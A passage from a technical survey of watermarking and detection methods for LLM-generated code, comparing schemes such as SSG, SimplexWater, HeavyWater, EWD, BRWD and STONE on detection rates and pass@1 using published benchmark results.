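| 0.99 and 0.01 | 163,000 | 13,800 | 3,450 |

Gu and colleagues combined SSG with the green list, SWEET and the entropy-weighted method EWD, and tested all of them on two models. The next table gives the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate and, after the slash, pass@1. The detection rates exclude outputs of 15 tokens or fewer.

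| Scheme | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, HumanEval | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, MBPP | Llama-3-8B, HumanEval | Llama-3-8B, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – / 31.8% | – / 42.3% | – / 34.1% | – / 56.3% |
| Green list | 22.0% / 26.2% | 37.8% / 38.4% | 13.4% / 27.4% | 21.1% / 51.9% |
| Green list with SSG | 39.0% / 25.6% | 58.7% / 37.0% | 14.0% / 32.3% | 85.5% / 51.6% |
| SWEET | 29.3% / 26.2% | 53.7% / 40.2% | 7.9% / 29.3% | 74.1% / 51.9% |
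| SWEET with SSG | 50.0% / 29.9% | 62.2% / 37.6% | 24.4% / 29.3% | 93.0% / 53.2% |
| EWD | 32.9% / 26.5% | 57.4% / 37.6% | 26.8% / 34.1% | 87.7% / 51.6% |
| EWD with SSG | 50.6% / 27.8% | 74.3% / 38.1% | 59.1% / 29.9% | 97.1% / 51.6% |

SSG raised the detection rate in all twelve comparisons, though by less than a percentage point for the green list with Llama on HumanEval. The gains with Qwen on HumanEval were large, but even the best detector there missed about half of the watermarked programs.

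The Llama results also show that a test's actual false-alarm rate can far exceed its nominal rate. At a nominal rate of 1%, the test flagged 8.5% of Llama's unmarked HumanEval programs and 13.6% of its unmarked MBPP programs, compared with 0.6% and 1.9% for Qwen. SWEET's 7.9% detection rate for Llama on HumanEval is therefore lower than the rate at which the test flagged unmarked programs.

### Whether SSG harms the code

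Gu and colleagues say that SSG improves detection without further lowering pass@1. Pass@1 rose in five of the twelve comparisons, fell in five and stayed the same in two, which looks like chance. But the test could easily miss a real loss because the pass rates are noisy. The green list and EWD generate programs by the same rule and differ only in how they detect the mark, so their pass rates should be equal. For Llama on HumanEval, they differed by 6.7 points (27.4% and 34.1%), even though each figure is an average of five runs.

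The paper's theoretical argument is weaker still. It shows only that SSG and the green list add the same average bonus across the vocabulary. The same average bonus can do different amounts of damage, because when two rival tokens both get a bonus, their relative probabilities don't change. The green list often gives both rivals a bonus, which SSG avoids.

When one token has a 99% probability and another has 1%, a model watermarked with a green list at δ = 2 writes the unlikely token 2.3% of the time on average. With SSG, it does so 3.5% of the time. Over 30 such positions, the chance of at least one unlikely token rises from 50% to 66%. A provider could offset this with a smaller δ, and SSG might still give a stronger signal than the green list alone. Combining SSG with SWEET also avoids most of this increase, because SWEET leaves nearly forced tokens unmarked.

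Sorting and pairing the whole vocabulary at every step slows generation, so Gu and colleagues apply SSG only to the k most likely tokens and split the rest at random. Pairing just the top two gave most of the benefit. They recommend k = 2 or k = 4 because higher values slowed generation and barely improved detection.

*WaterMod* (2025) also divides the vocabulary by rank. Gu and colleagues note that it colours all groups in the same pattern, whereas SSG makes a separate choice for each pair. On MBPP+, a version of MBPP with stricter tests, WaterMod had the best detection and the second-best pass@1 in a comparison with five existing methods. Its AUROC was about 0.83, while the method with the best pass@1 had an AUROC of 0.31, well below guessing. Balancing the two sides therefore seems to help outside the SSG experiments too.

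### SimplexWater: scores from an error-correcting code

Unlike STA-1 and SSG, which start from the green list, Tsur and colleagues start from the detector's score. They work out which scores and sampling rule would most clearly separate marked from unmarked text.

To write a token, the software uses a table of scores with a row for each token and a column for each value that the key can produce.

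1. The key selects a column at random, using the preceding tokens or a counter that goes up with every token.
2. The software decides how often to write each token in each column so that the expected score is as high as possible. On average over all columns, every token must keep the probability that the model gave it. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem, and the software solves it approximately with a standard method, Sinkhorn's algorithm.
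3. The software draws the next token from the probabilities for the selected column.

The detector finds the column for each token, looks up the score and averages the scores over the text, all without the model. In unmarked text the columns are unrelated to the tokens, so the average is lower than in watermarked text. Tsur and colleagues call this difference the detection gap.

SimplexWater allows only scores of 0 and 1. A small version with four tokens and three columns looks like this:

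| Token | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the model gives B a probability of 75% and A 25%. In columns 1 and 3, where B scores 1 and A scores 0, SimplexWater always writes B. In column 2, where both score 0, it writes A three quarters of the time. Since each column comes up a third of the time, A still appears 25% of the time. The average score is 2/3, compared with 1/2 without the watermark, a gap of 1/6.

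The gap depends on how many columns have different scores for the two tokens. If two rows were identical, choosing between those tokens could never affect the score. Designers of error-correcting codes, who represent messages as rows of 0s and 1s, also want any two rows to differ in many places, so that a few transmission errors can't turn one message into another. The number of places in which two rows differ is their Hamming distance, which is two for every pair of rows in the small table.

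A classical result, the Plotkin bound, limits how far apart all the rows of such a table can be. Tsur and colleagues use it to prove that, for a vocabulary of m tokens and a model that gives no token a probability above λ (with λ at least 0.5), the guaranteed gap is at most

m(1 − λ) / (2(m − 1))

Simplex codes, which give SimplexWater its name, reach this bound. With m = 4 and λ = 0.75, the bound is 1/6, as in the example. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and λ = 0.99, it is about 0.005. Many pairs of tokens give a larger gap than this worst-case guarantee, but no table of binary scores can guarantee more, because the model so rarely has an alternative to the likely token.

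### HeavyWater: rare but large scores

HeavyWater avoids the binary limit by allowing any number as a score. It fills the table before generation starts with random scores from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are relatively common.

Large scores help most when the model has little choice. If an alternative token has a probability of 1%, the watermark can output it in about 1% of the columns, and these are the columns where its score exceeds the likely token's score by the most. That difference is at most 1 with binary scores, but with heavy-tailed scores it is many times larger than usual in the best 1% of columns, so each rare choice adds more to the average.

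Tsur and colleagues proved that, as the number of columns grows, the guaranteed gap approaches

∫ Q(u) du, for u from 1 − λ to 1

A share u of all differences between two random scores lies below Q(u). At λ = 0.99, normally distributed scores give a gap of 0.038 standard deviations per token. Gumbel-distributed scores, which reproduce the Gumbel watermark when there are enough columns, give 0.044. The binary guarantee of 0.005 corresponds to only 0.01 standard deviations. Among the distributions the paper compares, the gamma distribution had the largest theoretical gap, but a lognormal distribution worked best in practice, so HeavyWater uses lognormal scores in a table with 1,024 columns.

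A drawback of heavy tails is that one very high score can lift the average of a short text, such as a 20-token command, even if a person wrote it. A bell-curve approximation would underestimate how often that happens. Tsur and colleagues found the approximation accurate at 300 tokens, but few commands are that long.

### Tests on code completion

Tsur and colleagues tested SimplexWater and HeavyWater on LCC, a set of code-completion tasks, with Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. They measured detection by the p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high. With Mistral-7B, HeavyWater had the strongest detection of the schemes that leave the average probabilities unchanged. SimplexWater gave a better trade-off between detection and distortion than the green list.

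In another test with Llama2-7B, they replaced a δ = 2 green list with their own schemes and kept the method for choosing the random numbers. The negative logarithm of the p-value rose by up to 250%, and the distortion fell. A 250% increase would lower a p-value of one in a hundred to one in ten million.

The paper has no pass@1 results for code. It measures distortion by the probability the original model assigns to the watermarked text, and a highly probable program can still fail its tests. Because both schemes preserve the average probabilities, they should cause few additional failures, but only running the programs against tests can confirm that. Users can strengthen either watermark by tilting, which scales up the probabilities of high-scoring tokens, though this no longer preserves the averages.

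Most of the experiments used a counter to choose the column. That produces good random numbers, but the counter's position is unknown when a detector receives a fragment of a longer answer. Tsur and colleagues also tried hashing the preceding tokens, which avoids this problem, and SimplexWater worked about as well.

Neither scheme can add a signal where the model has no choice of token. In tests on other tasks, HeavyWater's average result for long answers corresponded to a p-value of about one in 100 million. For questions that test understanding of concepts, the p-value was about 0.5, which is no evidence of a watermark.

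### The cost of limiting the key

OpenAI's textGrain also solves an optimal transport problem with keyed Gumbel scores, but it limits how much the key can influence the choice of token. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee worked out how this limit affects detection as the model becomes more certain. Let Δ be the total probability of all tokens other than the most likely one. With the best possible detector and unedited text, the length of text needed for detection grows roughly as 1/Δ for the Gumbel watermark and as 1/Δ² for textGrain with a fixed number of columns. If Δ falls from 10% to 1%, the Gumbel watermark needs about ten times as much text and textGrain about a hundred times as much.

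Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace textGrain's loss to its finite number of columns rather than to the limit on the key. Their variant of the Gumbel watermark keeps as much randomness as textGrain and remains detectable where textGrain does not. Letting the number of columns grow with the text recovers part of textGrain's loss. The usual Gumbel detector, which adds up scores, doesn't get the benefit either, since its required length also grows as 1/Δ². These results describe growth in long texts and give no figure for a particular command.

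### What each scheme needs and costs

| Scheme | Needed for detection | Effect on the output | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STA-1 | Key and text | Preserves each token's average probability | At most one more draw per token |
| STA-M | Key and text | Favours green tokens where the model is unsure | An entropy calculation and up to M more draws |
| SSG | Key, text, model and preferably the prompt | Pushes towards green tokens more consistently than a random split | Sorting for each token, and running the model again for detection |
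| SimplexWater and HeavyWater | Key, text and score table | Preserve each token's average probability unless tilted | About 30% slower generation |

The 30% slowdown is for Llama2-7B. On the same model, Tsur and colleagues measured a similar slowdown for SynthID-Text and about 10% for the green list and the Gumbel watermark. Detection is fast for schemes that only count or look up scores. Mao and colleagues checked 500 passages for the STA-1 watermark in 46 seconds, while the detector for inverse transform sampling took four hours.

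The papers do not show which scheme is best for code, because they use different models, tasks and measures of detection. HeavyWater is the most promising choice for a provider that wants to preserve the model's probabilities and detect the watermark without the model, but it still needs to be tested for whether the watermarked programs work. SSG has the clearest evidence of better detection on code, but its detector has to reconstruct which tokens were the main candidates at each step, which depends on the model's context, including the prompt. When Gu and colleagues replaced the original prompts with a general one, most of SSG's gains on HumanEval disappeared.

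## Detecting the mark without the original prompt

Other schemes, like SSG, have detectors that work better with the prompt. Any detector that ignores or discounts forced tokens must first identify them, but the finished text does not show which tokens were forced. The usual method is to run the text through the model again, but the model's probabilities also depend on the user's request, which the detector may not have.

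When a request names the directory for a `find` command, the model copies it. A detector that doesn't see the request calculates a high entropy for the path, because the command could have searched any directory, and so counts the path's tokens. Missing context makes text less predictable on average, so the detector usually errs by counting forced tokens as if the model had chosen them freely. In the earlier example of a 200-token program, counting only the 50 tokens with a real choice gave a z-score of 4.2. If the detector wrongly adds 50 forced tokens, half of them green by chance, the z-score falls to 3.0.

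A wrong entropy estimate makes the detector miss marked texts, but it doesn't cause extra false accusations as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the key.

### Generic prompts and smaller models

Lee and colleagues tested SWEET with five generic prompts they wrote to replace the real ones. One was the opening line of a function called `solution` that accepts any arguments. They put each prompt in front of the program and averaged the five z-scores, which takes five runs of the model per text instead of one. Averaging doesn't make the test less strict, because the average of five normally distributed scores varies no more than a single score. On HumanEval, SWEET's AUROC was lower than with the real prompts, but SWEET still offered a better trade-off between detection and working code than the green list at every entropy threshold they tried.

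The detector can also use a smaller model than the one that generated the text. Lee and colleagues generated programs with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and calculated the entropies with the 7-billion-parameter version. Detection became only slightly worse, possibly because both models learned from the same training data. The smaller model is still about half the size of the original, so the saving is modest.

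In *Invisible Entropy*, Gu and colleagues tried much smaller substitutes for StarCoder, which has 15.5 billion parameters. At a false-alarm rate below 5%, SWEET detected 78.9% of marked HumanEval programs with the full model, 72.2% with a related 3-billion-parameter model and 61.5% with a related 1-billion-parameter model. Model size may not explain the whole drop, because the full-model test used programs that SWEET had marked, while the other two used programs with the ordinary green-list watermark. Counting every token detected 65.2% of those green-list programs, so at this false-alarm rate, using the smallest model's entropy estimates made detection worse.

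### Weighting tokens by entropy

SWEET's detector treats a token just above the threshold exactly like one far above it, and a small error in the entropy can move a token from one side to the other. EWD, the entropy-weighted detector that appeared in the CATMark and SSG comparisons, has no threshold. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, give each token a weight W. In the simplest version, W is the token's spike entropy minus the lowest possible spike entropy, so a completely forced token has a weight of zero. The z-score becomes

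z′ = (Σ_green W_t − γ Σ W_t) / √(γ(1 − γ) Σ W_t²)

where the first sum covers the green tokens and the other two cover all tokens. If all weights are equal, this is the ordinary green-list score.

With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, an even choice between two tokens has a weight of 0.157, a 90-to-10 choice 0.059 and a 99-to-1 choice 0.007. Multiplying all weights by the same number doesn't change the score, so they can be rounded to 1, 0.4 and 0.04. Suppose a marked output has 20 tokens:

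| Kind of choice | Tokens | Weight of each | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 90 to 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 99 to 1 | 12 | 0.04 | 5 |

The green tokens have a total weight of 5.4. Unmarked text would average 3.04, with a standard deviation of 1.08, so z′ is 2.2. Counting all 20 tokens equally gives a z-score of only 0.9. SWEET's detector, with a threshold that excludes the last row, gives 2.1, so most of the improvement comes from discounting the forced tokens rather than from the exact weights.

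The example also shows a limit for short outputs. Even if all 20 tokens were green, z′ would be only 2.8, so an output with these weights could not pass the usual threshold of 4.

For a 200-token text with an average spike entropy of 0.608 and a threshold of 2, Lu and colleagues calculated miss rates of 84.1% for the plain count, 41.7% for SWEET's detector and 33.4% for EWD. Actual miss rates can be lower because the calculation uses Kirchenbauer and colleagues' guaranteed minimum of green tokens.

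They also tested all three detectors on the same green-list programs from StarCoder. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, EWD detected 46.6% on HumanEval, SWEET's detector 45.5% and the plain count 33.1%. On MBPP, the rates were 56.7%, 40.9% and 11.5%. EWD adds little computation time, taking 0.08 seconds to check a 200-token text compared with 0.04 for the plain count.

Most of this advantage disappeared when a generic prompt replaced the MBPP prompts. With the original prompts and a 5% false-alarm limit, EWD detected 74.4% of programs, SWEET's detector 65.0% and the plain count 34.8%. For the generic prompt, the paper gives only F1 scores, which combine detections and false alarms. These scores imply detection rates of about 45% for EWD and 43% for SWEET's detector. EWD's lead over the plain count shrank from 40 percentage points to about 10.

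Replacing the original model with a smaller one hurts detection less than removing the prompt does, at least when the two models are closely related. In *Invisible Entropy*'s tests, replacing StarCoder with the 1-billion-parameter model lowered EWD's detection rate from 78.0% to 74.5% on HumanEval and from 67.8% to 56.7% on MBPP.

### Using the probabilities themselves

Entropy measures how much choice there was at a position, but it doesn't depend on which token the model wrote. *Low-Entropy Watermark Detection via Bayes' Rule Derived Detector* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2025) points out that a nearly forced position can contain strong evidence. In the earlier 99-to-1 example, the watermark makes the unlikely token about seven times as likely if that token is green and its rival is red. Finding that token is strong evidence of the watermark, but EWD gives it almost no weight because the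 entropy is low.

Their detector, BRWD, compares each token's probability with and without the watermark. Each token's score is the logarithm of the probability that the marked model would write it, divided by the probability that the unmarked model would. For a green-list watermark, this is

score = δ × 1[green] − ln(1 + (e^δ − 1)G)

G is the total probability of the green tokens before watermarking. The first term is δ for a green token and zero for a red one. The detector adds up the scores and flags the text if the total exceeds a threshold.

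The table shows how much a single token adds to the EWD and BRWD totals when γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and the model has two possible tokens of different colours. The detectors use different scales, so values can only be meaningfully compared within a column.

| Probability of the green token | Token in the text | EWD | BRWD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Green | +0.50 | +0.57 |
| 50% | Red | −0.50 | −1.43 |
| 1% | Green | +0.02 | +1.94 |
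| 1% | Red | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| 99% | Green | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| 99% | Red | −0.02 | −1.99 |

Huang, Su and colleagues proved that, for a given prompt and model, no detector with the same or a lower false-alarm rate can detect more marked texts than BRWD. The proof covers only false alarms on unmarked answers from the same model, whereas a false accusation concerns text that a person wrote. The ideal score would divide by the probability that a person would write the text, but nobody knows that probability, so BRWD divides by the unmarked model's probability instead.

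People sometimes write tokens that the model gives a low probability, and each one can add almost 2 to the score if it is green. A provider therefore can't derive the threshold for human text from the theorem. It could instead score the same text with many unused keys and flag it only if the real key's score is among the highest 1%. Text by someone who doesn't know the key then has at most about a 1% chance of being falsely flagged, however unusual its style. The provider would need to run the model only once per text, since the probabilities don't depend on the key.

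Huang, Su and colleagues tested BRWD on green-list programs from StarCoder2-7B at a temperature of 0.2, leaving out texts of 15 tokens or fewer. Each cell gives the detection rates at false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%.

| Detector | HumanEval, real prompt | HumanEval, generic prompt | MBPP, real prompt | MBPP, generic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 10.9% / 29.4% | 9.7% / 29.0% | 8.0% / 24.3% | 8.0% / 24.3% |
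| EWD | 44.5% / 60.5% | 24.6% / 42.1% | 35.1% / 66.4% | 17.1% / 36.9% |
| BRWD | 63.9% / 83.2% | 29.8% / 44.7% | 43.6% / 91.3% | 28.9% / 66.8% |

BRWD had the highest detection rate in every column, but its lead on HumanEval nearly disappeared without the prompt. On MBPP with the real prompts, its detection rate more than doubled when the false-alarm limit rose from 1% to 5%. This suggests that a few human programs scored very high, as expected from a detector that weights unusual tokens so heavily. The 1% figures for HumanEval are also rough because they depend on one or two human programs.

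The prompt mattered even more in mathematics, where a solution depends on the numbers in the question. With DeepSeekMath-7B and a false-alarm rate of 1%, BRWD detected 91.0% of marked solutions to school-level word problems when given the question and 27.3% when given a generic prompt. Detection declined less for longer texts when the prompt was missing, presumably because it is easier to infer the user's request from a long text than from a short command.

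Editing also affects the estimates, because the detector calculates its probabilities from the edited text. After Huang, Su and colleagues renamed half of the variables in marked MBPP programs, BRWD detected 47.0% of the programs and EWD 29.9%, both at a 5% false-alarm rate. At a 1% rate, EWD detected slightly more, with 15.9% against BRWD's 14.8%.

One experiment measured how much BRWD loses by using the model's probabilities in place of the true probabilities for human text. It used artificial "human" programs, generated by adding random noise to Llama 2's logits, so that their true probabilities could be calculated. At one noise level, these programs were about as predictable to the original model as real human solutions. At that level, the average scores of marked and unmarked programs differed by 16.5 when BRWD used the model's probabilities and by 89.2 when it used the true ones.

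However, part of that difference is unrelated to the watermark. The ideal score also rises when a text is more typical of the model than of a human writer, so it partly works as an ordinary detector of machine-written text.

### Predicting entropy with a small network

*Invisible Entropy* replaces the original model with a network of 130 million parameters, less than 1% of StarCoder's size. The software converts the text so far into tokens for SimCSE, a small embedding model that summarises the text as a list of numbers. A second small network predicts whether the next token's entropy is above or below a threshold. Gu and colleagues trained this network on 374 MBPP problems. They cut the problems off after every token to produce nearly 30,000 examples and used StarCoder to label them.

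They also tried to predict the entropy itself, but the prediction fell into the right range only 37% of the time on MBPP. Predicting only whether the entropy was above or below a threshold worked better. For thresholds from 0.3 to 1.5, the network was right for 81% to 87% of positions in the MBPP test problems and 67% to 76% in HumanEval, which it was not trained on.

These accuracies are less impressive than they look because most tokens in code have low entropy. In one of the paper's examples, 12% of the tokens were above the entropy threshold of 0.9, so a network that labeled every token low-entropy would have been 88% accurate.

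Even so, the detection rate was 78.7% on HumanEval and 53.4% on MBPP, at a false-alarm rate below 5%. SWEET with the full StarCoder model reached 78.9% and 53.6%, with slightly better pass rates on both sets. EWD with the full model did better on MBPP, at 67.8%. The small network does well despite its errors partly because it also chooses which tokens to mark during generation. If it makes the same mistake both times, the detector still examines the tokens that the generator marked. Gu and colleagues found that using the network for both steps worked better than using it only for detection. When they added errors to the detector's entropy labels alone, detection worsened as the share of errors rose.

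The threshold causes a similar problem, because the generator may choose a different one for each answer. The Threshold Navigator search described earlier lets the detector look for a threshold without receiving it from the generator. In Gu and colleagues' tests, removing the search lowered AUROC, and adding it to SWEET improved that scheme. But because the search depends on the key, bad entropy estimates can also affect the false-alarm rate.

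The network lets a provider offer detection without giving away its model, but Gu and colleagues trained it on code preceded by the prompt. Without the prompt, it has no more information about what the user requested than a large model would. It also saved little time, taking 100 seconds in total to check HumanEval, compared with 111 for SWEET and 56 for the plain count.

### Grammar instead of entropy

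A detector could avoid the model entirely by using a measure that depends only on the text. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Linguistics-Aware LLM Watermarking via Syntactic Predictability*, use grammar for this. Their scheme, STELA, labels words by part of speech, such as noun or verb, and measures how predictable the next label is:

λ(c) = H(next label | c) / log K

Here c is the sequence of preceding labels, and K is the number of different labels that follow c in a collection of human text. The value is 0 if only one label can follow c and 1 if all K labels are equally common. For English, c is just the one preceding label, and the table of values comes from 20,000 Wikipedia and web documents.

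STELA multiplies the green-list bonus by λ during generation. The detector labels the text, looks up the same λ values and uses them as the weights in EWD's formula. It needs the table, the labelling software and the key, but not the model or the prompt.

Park and colleagues tested STELA on stories, news and web text in English, Chinese and Korean. For each of three small models, STELA had the highest average detection rate across the three languages. The methods' results were closer in English. On English stories by Llama-3.2-1B, the detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate were 95.0% for the plain green list, 93.8% for STELA, 87.0% for EWD and 85.0% for SWEET.

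They did not test code, and there is good reason to expect the method to do badly on it. Grammar determines what kind of token comes next, but the model's choice is often which token of that kind to write. After `def`, Python requires a name, so λ would be zero if the labels were "name", "keyword" and so on, even though the name is one of the freest choices in the program. After `return`, the grammar allows many kinds of token, but a function that has been counting in `total` must return `total`.

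A large λ in the wrong place could also damage the program. At the strength Park and colleagues used for English, the bonus reaches about 3.5 where λ is 1. A green token with a probability of 1% would then appear about 25% of the time if the correct token were red. Park and colleagues warn that detection gets worse when the labelling software makes mistakes or when the text differs greatly from the collection used to build the table.

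*Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes LUNA, a later scheme from the same group that avoids the bonus. LUNA uses SynthID-Text's tournament with 5, 15 or 30 rounds, depending on λ. The number of rounds doesn't depend on the key, so each token's average probability is unchanged even if the grammatical estimate is wrong. LUNA's AUROC was 0.996 across six human languages and two kinds of text. For code, a poor estimate would still waste rounds on forced tokens and give those tokens too much weight at detection.

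Both papers present their schemes as a way for outsiders to check text, but outsiders would still need the key. Anyone with the key can work out which tokens score well, then write text that passes the test or edit a marked text until it fails. Lee and colleagues warn that someone who learns a watermark's rule could put a model's mark on harmful text. A provider could keep the key private by running the detector as a service, but then the public would have to trust the provider's answer.

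### Adding a machine-text classifier

Ordinary classifiers look for wording typical of language models, so they need neither a key nor a prompt. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) combines such a classifier with a watermark test. The system flags a text if its watermark score reaches a threshold. Otherwise, it runs the classifier and flags the text if the classifier's score reaches a second threshold. The watermark test runs first because it takes less compute and leaves fewer texts for the classifier to check.

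A high watermark score is good evidence that a text is marked, but a low one can mean either that the text is unmarked or that it is marked and has too little entropy. A classifier for AI-generated text can help with marked, low-entropy text if the text has other features typical of a model, such as its usual way of explaining a calculation. In one test with Aaronson's watermark, Binoculars, one such classifier, was right about 93.1% of texts, and the watermark detector was right about 90.4%. Classifiers may help little with short programs. Those that Lee and colleagues tried had an AUROC of about 0.6 at best on HumanEval, MBPP and DS-1000, although the best one reached 0.89 on the much longer programs in ClassEval.

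If the watermark test and the classifier each have a false-alarm rate of 1%, the combined rate can be as high as 2%. A provider can correct for this by making both thresholds stricter. However, the watermark's 1% can hold for every writer who doesn't know the key, while the classifier's is only an average over the human texts in its test set. If a person's style resembles a model's, the classifier may flag nearly everything they write, whatever the key.

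A variant of the system adds a lower threshold for the watermark score, on the assumption that even weakly marked texts score somewhat higher than unmarked ones. Texts below this threshold count as unmarked, and only those between the two thresholds go to the classifier. This restores part of the guarantee. If 10% of unmarked texts pass the lower threshold, a person whose style always triggers the classifier faces a false-alarm rate of about 10% instead of 100%. But a marked text with an expected z-score of 1 would fall below that threshold about 60% of the time, and a completely forced command would do so 90% of the time.

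## Choosing what to mark by syntax and meaning

SWEET and the schemes that build on it treat a token as safe to change if the model's next-token distribution has high entropy. This is usually right for the name of a new variable, but entropy can also be high where the choice is between `if` and `while`, or between two values for a time limit, and a wrong choice there changes what the program does. Some schemes therefore choose which tokens to mark by their role in the program. Others leave the sampling unchanged and choose between finished versions of the program that do the same thing.

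### Leaving the syntax unmarked

Kim, Park and Han (2025), in *Marking Code Without Breaking It*, tested the assumption on Python code from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, versions of the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks with stricter tests. They sorted the tokens into keywords, whitespace, built-in types such as `int`, delimiters such as brackets and colons, and operators. They put everything else, including names, numbers and text strings, in a remainder class. With the model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, keywords had the highest average entropy. This is consistent with the earlier finding that names make up most high-entropy tokens, because a program usually contains far more names than keywords.

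Their scheme, STONE, marks only the remainder class:

1. The software draws a candidate token from the model's original distribution.
2. If the candidate is on a fixed list of syntax tokens, the software draws the final token from the original distribution too.
3. Otherwise, it draws the final token by the ordinary green-list method.

The detector skips every token on the syntax list and calculates the usual z-score from the rest. It doesn't need the model or the prompt, and it checked the HumanEval+ programs in 4.6 seconds, compared with 34.7 for SWEET.

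Suppose the next token has a 99% probability of being a colon and a 1% probability of being a wrong name, and the colon is red and the name green. With δ = 2, the ordinary green list raises the wrong name's probability to about 7%. STONE raises it only to 1.06%, because the candidate is almost always the colon. But STONE doesn't protect a forced name in this way, because it has no entropy test. If `total` has a probability of 99% after `return` and a wrong name has 1%, the wrong name can still reach 7%. Step 3 also draws from the whole vocabulary, so the bonus can occasionally replace a name with a green bracket.

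The table gives pass@1 before the slash and AUROC after it. Kim and colleagues used δ = 1 for MBPP+ and 0.5 for the other sets, at a temperature of 1. The C++ and Java problems are translations of HumanEval.

| Method | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 57.1% / – | 59.5% / – | – | – |
| Green list | 49.9% / 0.831 | 57.3% / 0.523 | 57.6% / 0.621 | 38.7% / 0.546 |
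| EWD | 49.9% / 0.965 | 57.3% / 0.730 | 57.6% / 0.681 | 38.7% / 0.646 |
| SWEET | 50.2% / 0.867 | 57.4% / 0.710 | 58.4% / 0.641 | 41.3% / 0.580 |
| STONE | 57.1% / 0.982 | 58.7% / 0.777 | 62.2% / 0.729 | 44.5% / 0.721 |

STONE had the best pass rate and AUROC on all four sets. The paper reports a 7.57% gain in correctness over SWEET, but this is relative; the average difference is 3.8 percentage points. With another model, Llama-3.1-8B, STONE again had the best pass rates, but EWD was slightly easier to detect on HumanEval+.

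Kim and colleagues don't give detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate. If the scores of marked and human programs followed bell curves of equal width, STONE's AUROC values would correspond to detection rates of about 74% on MBPP+ and about 11% on HumanEval+ at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The high entropy of keywords explains little of SWEET's lower pass rates, because keywords were only about 1% of the tokens that SWEET marked on HumanEval+. Syntax tokens as a whole made up 12.6%, and most of those were delimiters and whitespace. On MBPP+, where STONE's lead was largest, SWEET's rule selects about one syntax token in a typical 40-token solution, so marking syntax may not account for the whole seven-point gap.

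Correct grammar doesn't guarantee a working program. Kim and colleagues ran CodeIP, an earlier scheme that uses a trained network to predict the grammatical type of the next token. Its AUROC was above 0.94 on every set, but only 1.8% of its HumanEval+ solutions passed the tests, and none of its C++ solutions did.

### One score for three goals

To compare schemes by a single number, Kim and colleagues propose STEM:

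STEM = α × correctness + β × detectability + ζ × imperceptibility

The three weights add up to 1. Correctness is the pass rate, and detectability is the AUROC. Imperceptibility is 1 minus the relative change in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If watermarking raises the average perplexity from 3.0 to 3.3, imperceptibility is 0.9.

With equal weights, STONE scored 0.781 on HumanEval+, EWD 0.763, SWEET 0.754 and the green list 0.694. These scores understate the differences between the schemes, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5 and unchanged text gets a full point for imperceptibility. A watermark that did nothing would score 0.698 on HumanEval+, slightly more than the green list. A provider would learn more from looking at the three component scores separately.

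### Values that have to be exact

STONE's remainder class contains many tokens that have to be exact, such as numbers and file names, and an entropy threshold doesn't reliably protect them. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions about Wikipedia passages that contained the answers. Many of the tokens that carried the facts had an entropy above 0.695, SWEET's threshold in this test, so SWEET marked them.

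*Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* also measured the loss of accuracy across 1,000 pairs of marked and unmarked answers, with every watermark tuned to a detection rate of 90% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Accuracy fell by 15.0 percentage points with SWEET, 12.9 with the green list, 3.7 with the Gumbel watermark and 2.7 with a version of SynthID-Text. SWEET may have lost the most accuracy because it marks fewer tokens and so must bias each one more strongly. In one example, a watermark changed a patient's lowest blood sugar reading from 78 to 73.

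The experiment used prose, but commands have the same weakness. The earlier `find` command was meant to delete log files older than seven days, but `-mtime +7` matches only files that are at least eight days old, so `-mtime +6` comes closer to the request. A model could well give the two options similar probabilities. The entropy would then be high, even though the choice determines which files the command deletes.

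The paper's remedy, withholding the bonus from tokens that appear as facts in the supplied passage, cut SWEET's loss from 15.0 points to 1.9. A provider could likewise exempt every path, version number and flag value that appears in the user's request. That would protect `/var/log/myapp` and the 16 in `postgres:16`, but not `/var/lib/postgresql/data`, which the model has to supply from its training. Exempting all paths and values would be safer, but in the `find` command it would leave little to mark except the order of the tests, the quotation marks and the optional `-type f`.

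Some errors remain even with the exemption, because earlier marked words can draw the model's attention away from the facts. In tests with the green list, these made up most of the errors after about 70 tokens. A command is shorter than that, but a chatbot often writes an explanation first, so the command may come after that point.

### Rewriting the finished program

Watermarking software can avoid wrong values altogether by letting the model finish the program and then choosing between equivalent ways of writing it. *Towards Code Watermarking with Dual-Channel Transformations* (2023) describes SrcMarker, an early system of this kind that hides bits in both the names and the structure of a program. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed the idea further in *MATRIX*.

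One of their examples is a Python function that looks for the first number whose factorial is divisible by x. The original uses the names `n` and `factorial` and counts upwards with `n += 1`. In the marked version, the names are `N` and `Factorial_val`, the count is `N = N + 1`, and there is an unnecessary `else` after a branch that returns. Both versions compute the same thing. The marking takes four steps:

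1. A parser finds the anchor points, which are places where a fixed rule can rewrite the code or undo the rewriting. One rule turns a loop that fills a list into a one-line expression. Each variable has three anchor points of its own, since the software can add an underscore, capitalise the first letter or add a suffix.
2. Each anchor point is a 1 if the code there is in the rewritten form and a 0 if it isn't. The software divides the anchor points into groups, and each group represents one bit of a message. The bit is 1 if enough of the group's anchor points are 1.
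3. A secret table of 0s and 1s, the parity-check matrix M, adds a set of checks. Each check covers some of the anchor points and requires an odd number of 1s among them if the corresponding message bit is 1, and an even number if it is 0.
4. The software picks one of the patterns that meet all these conditions at random and rewrites the program to match.

In symbols, the checks are

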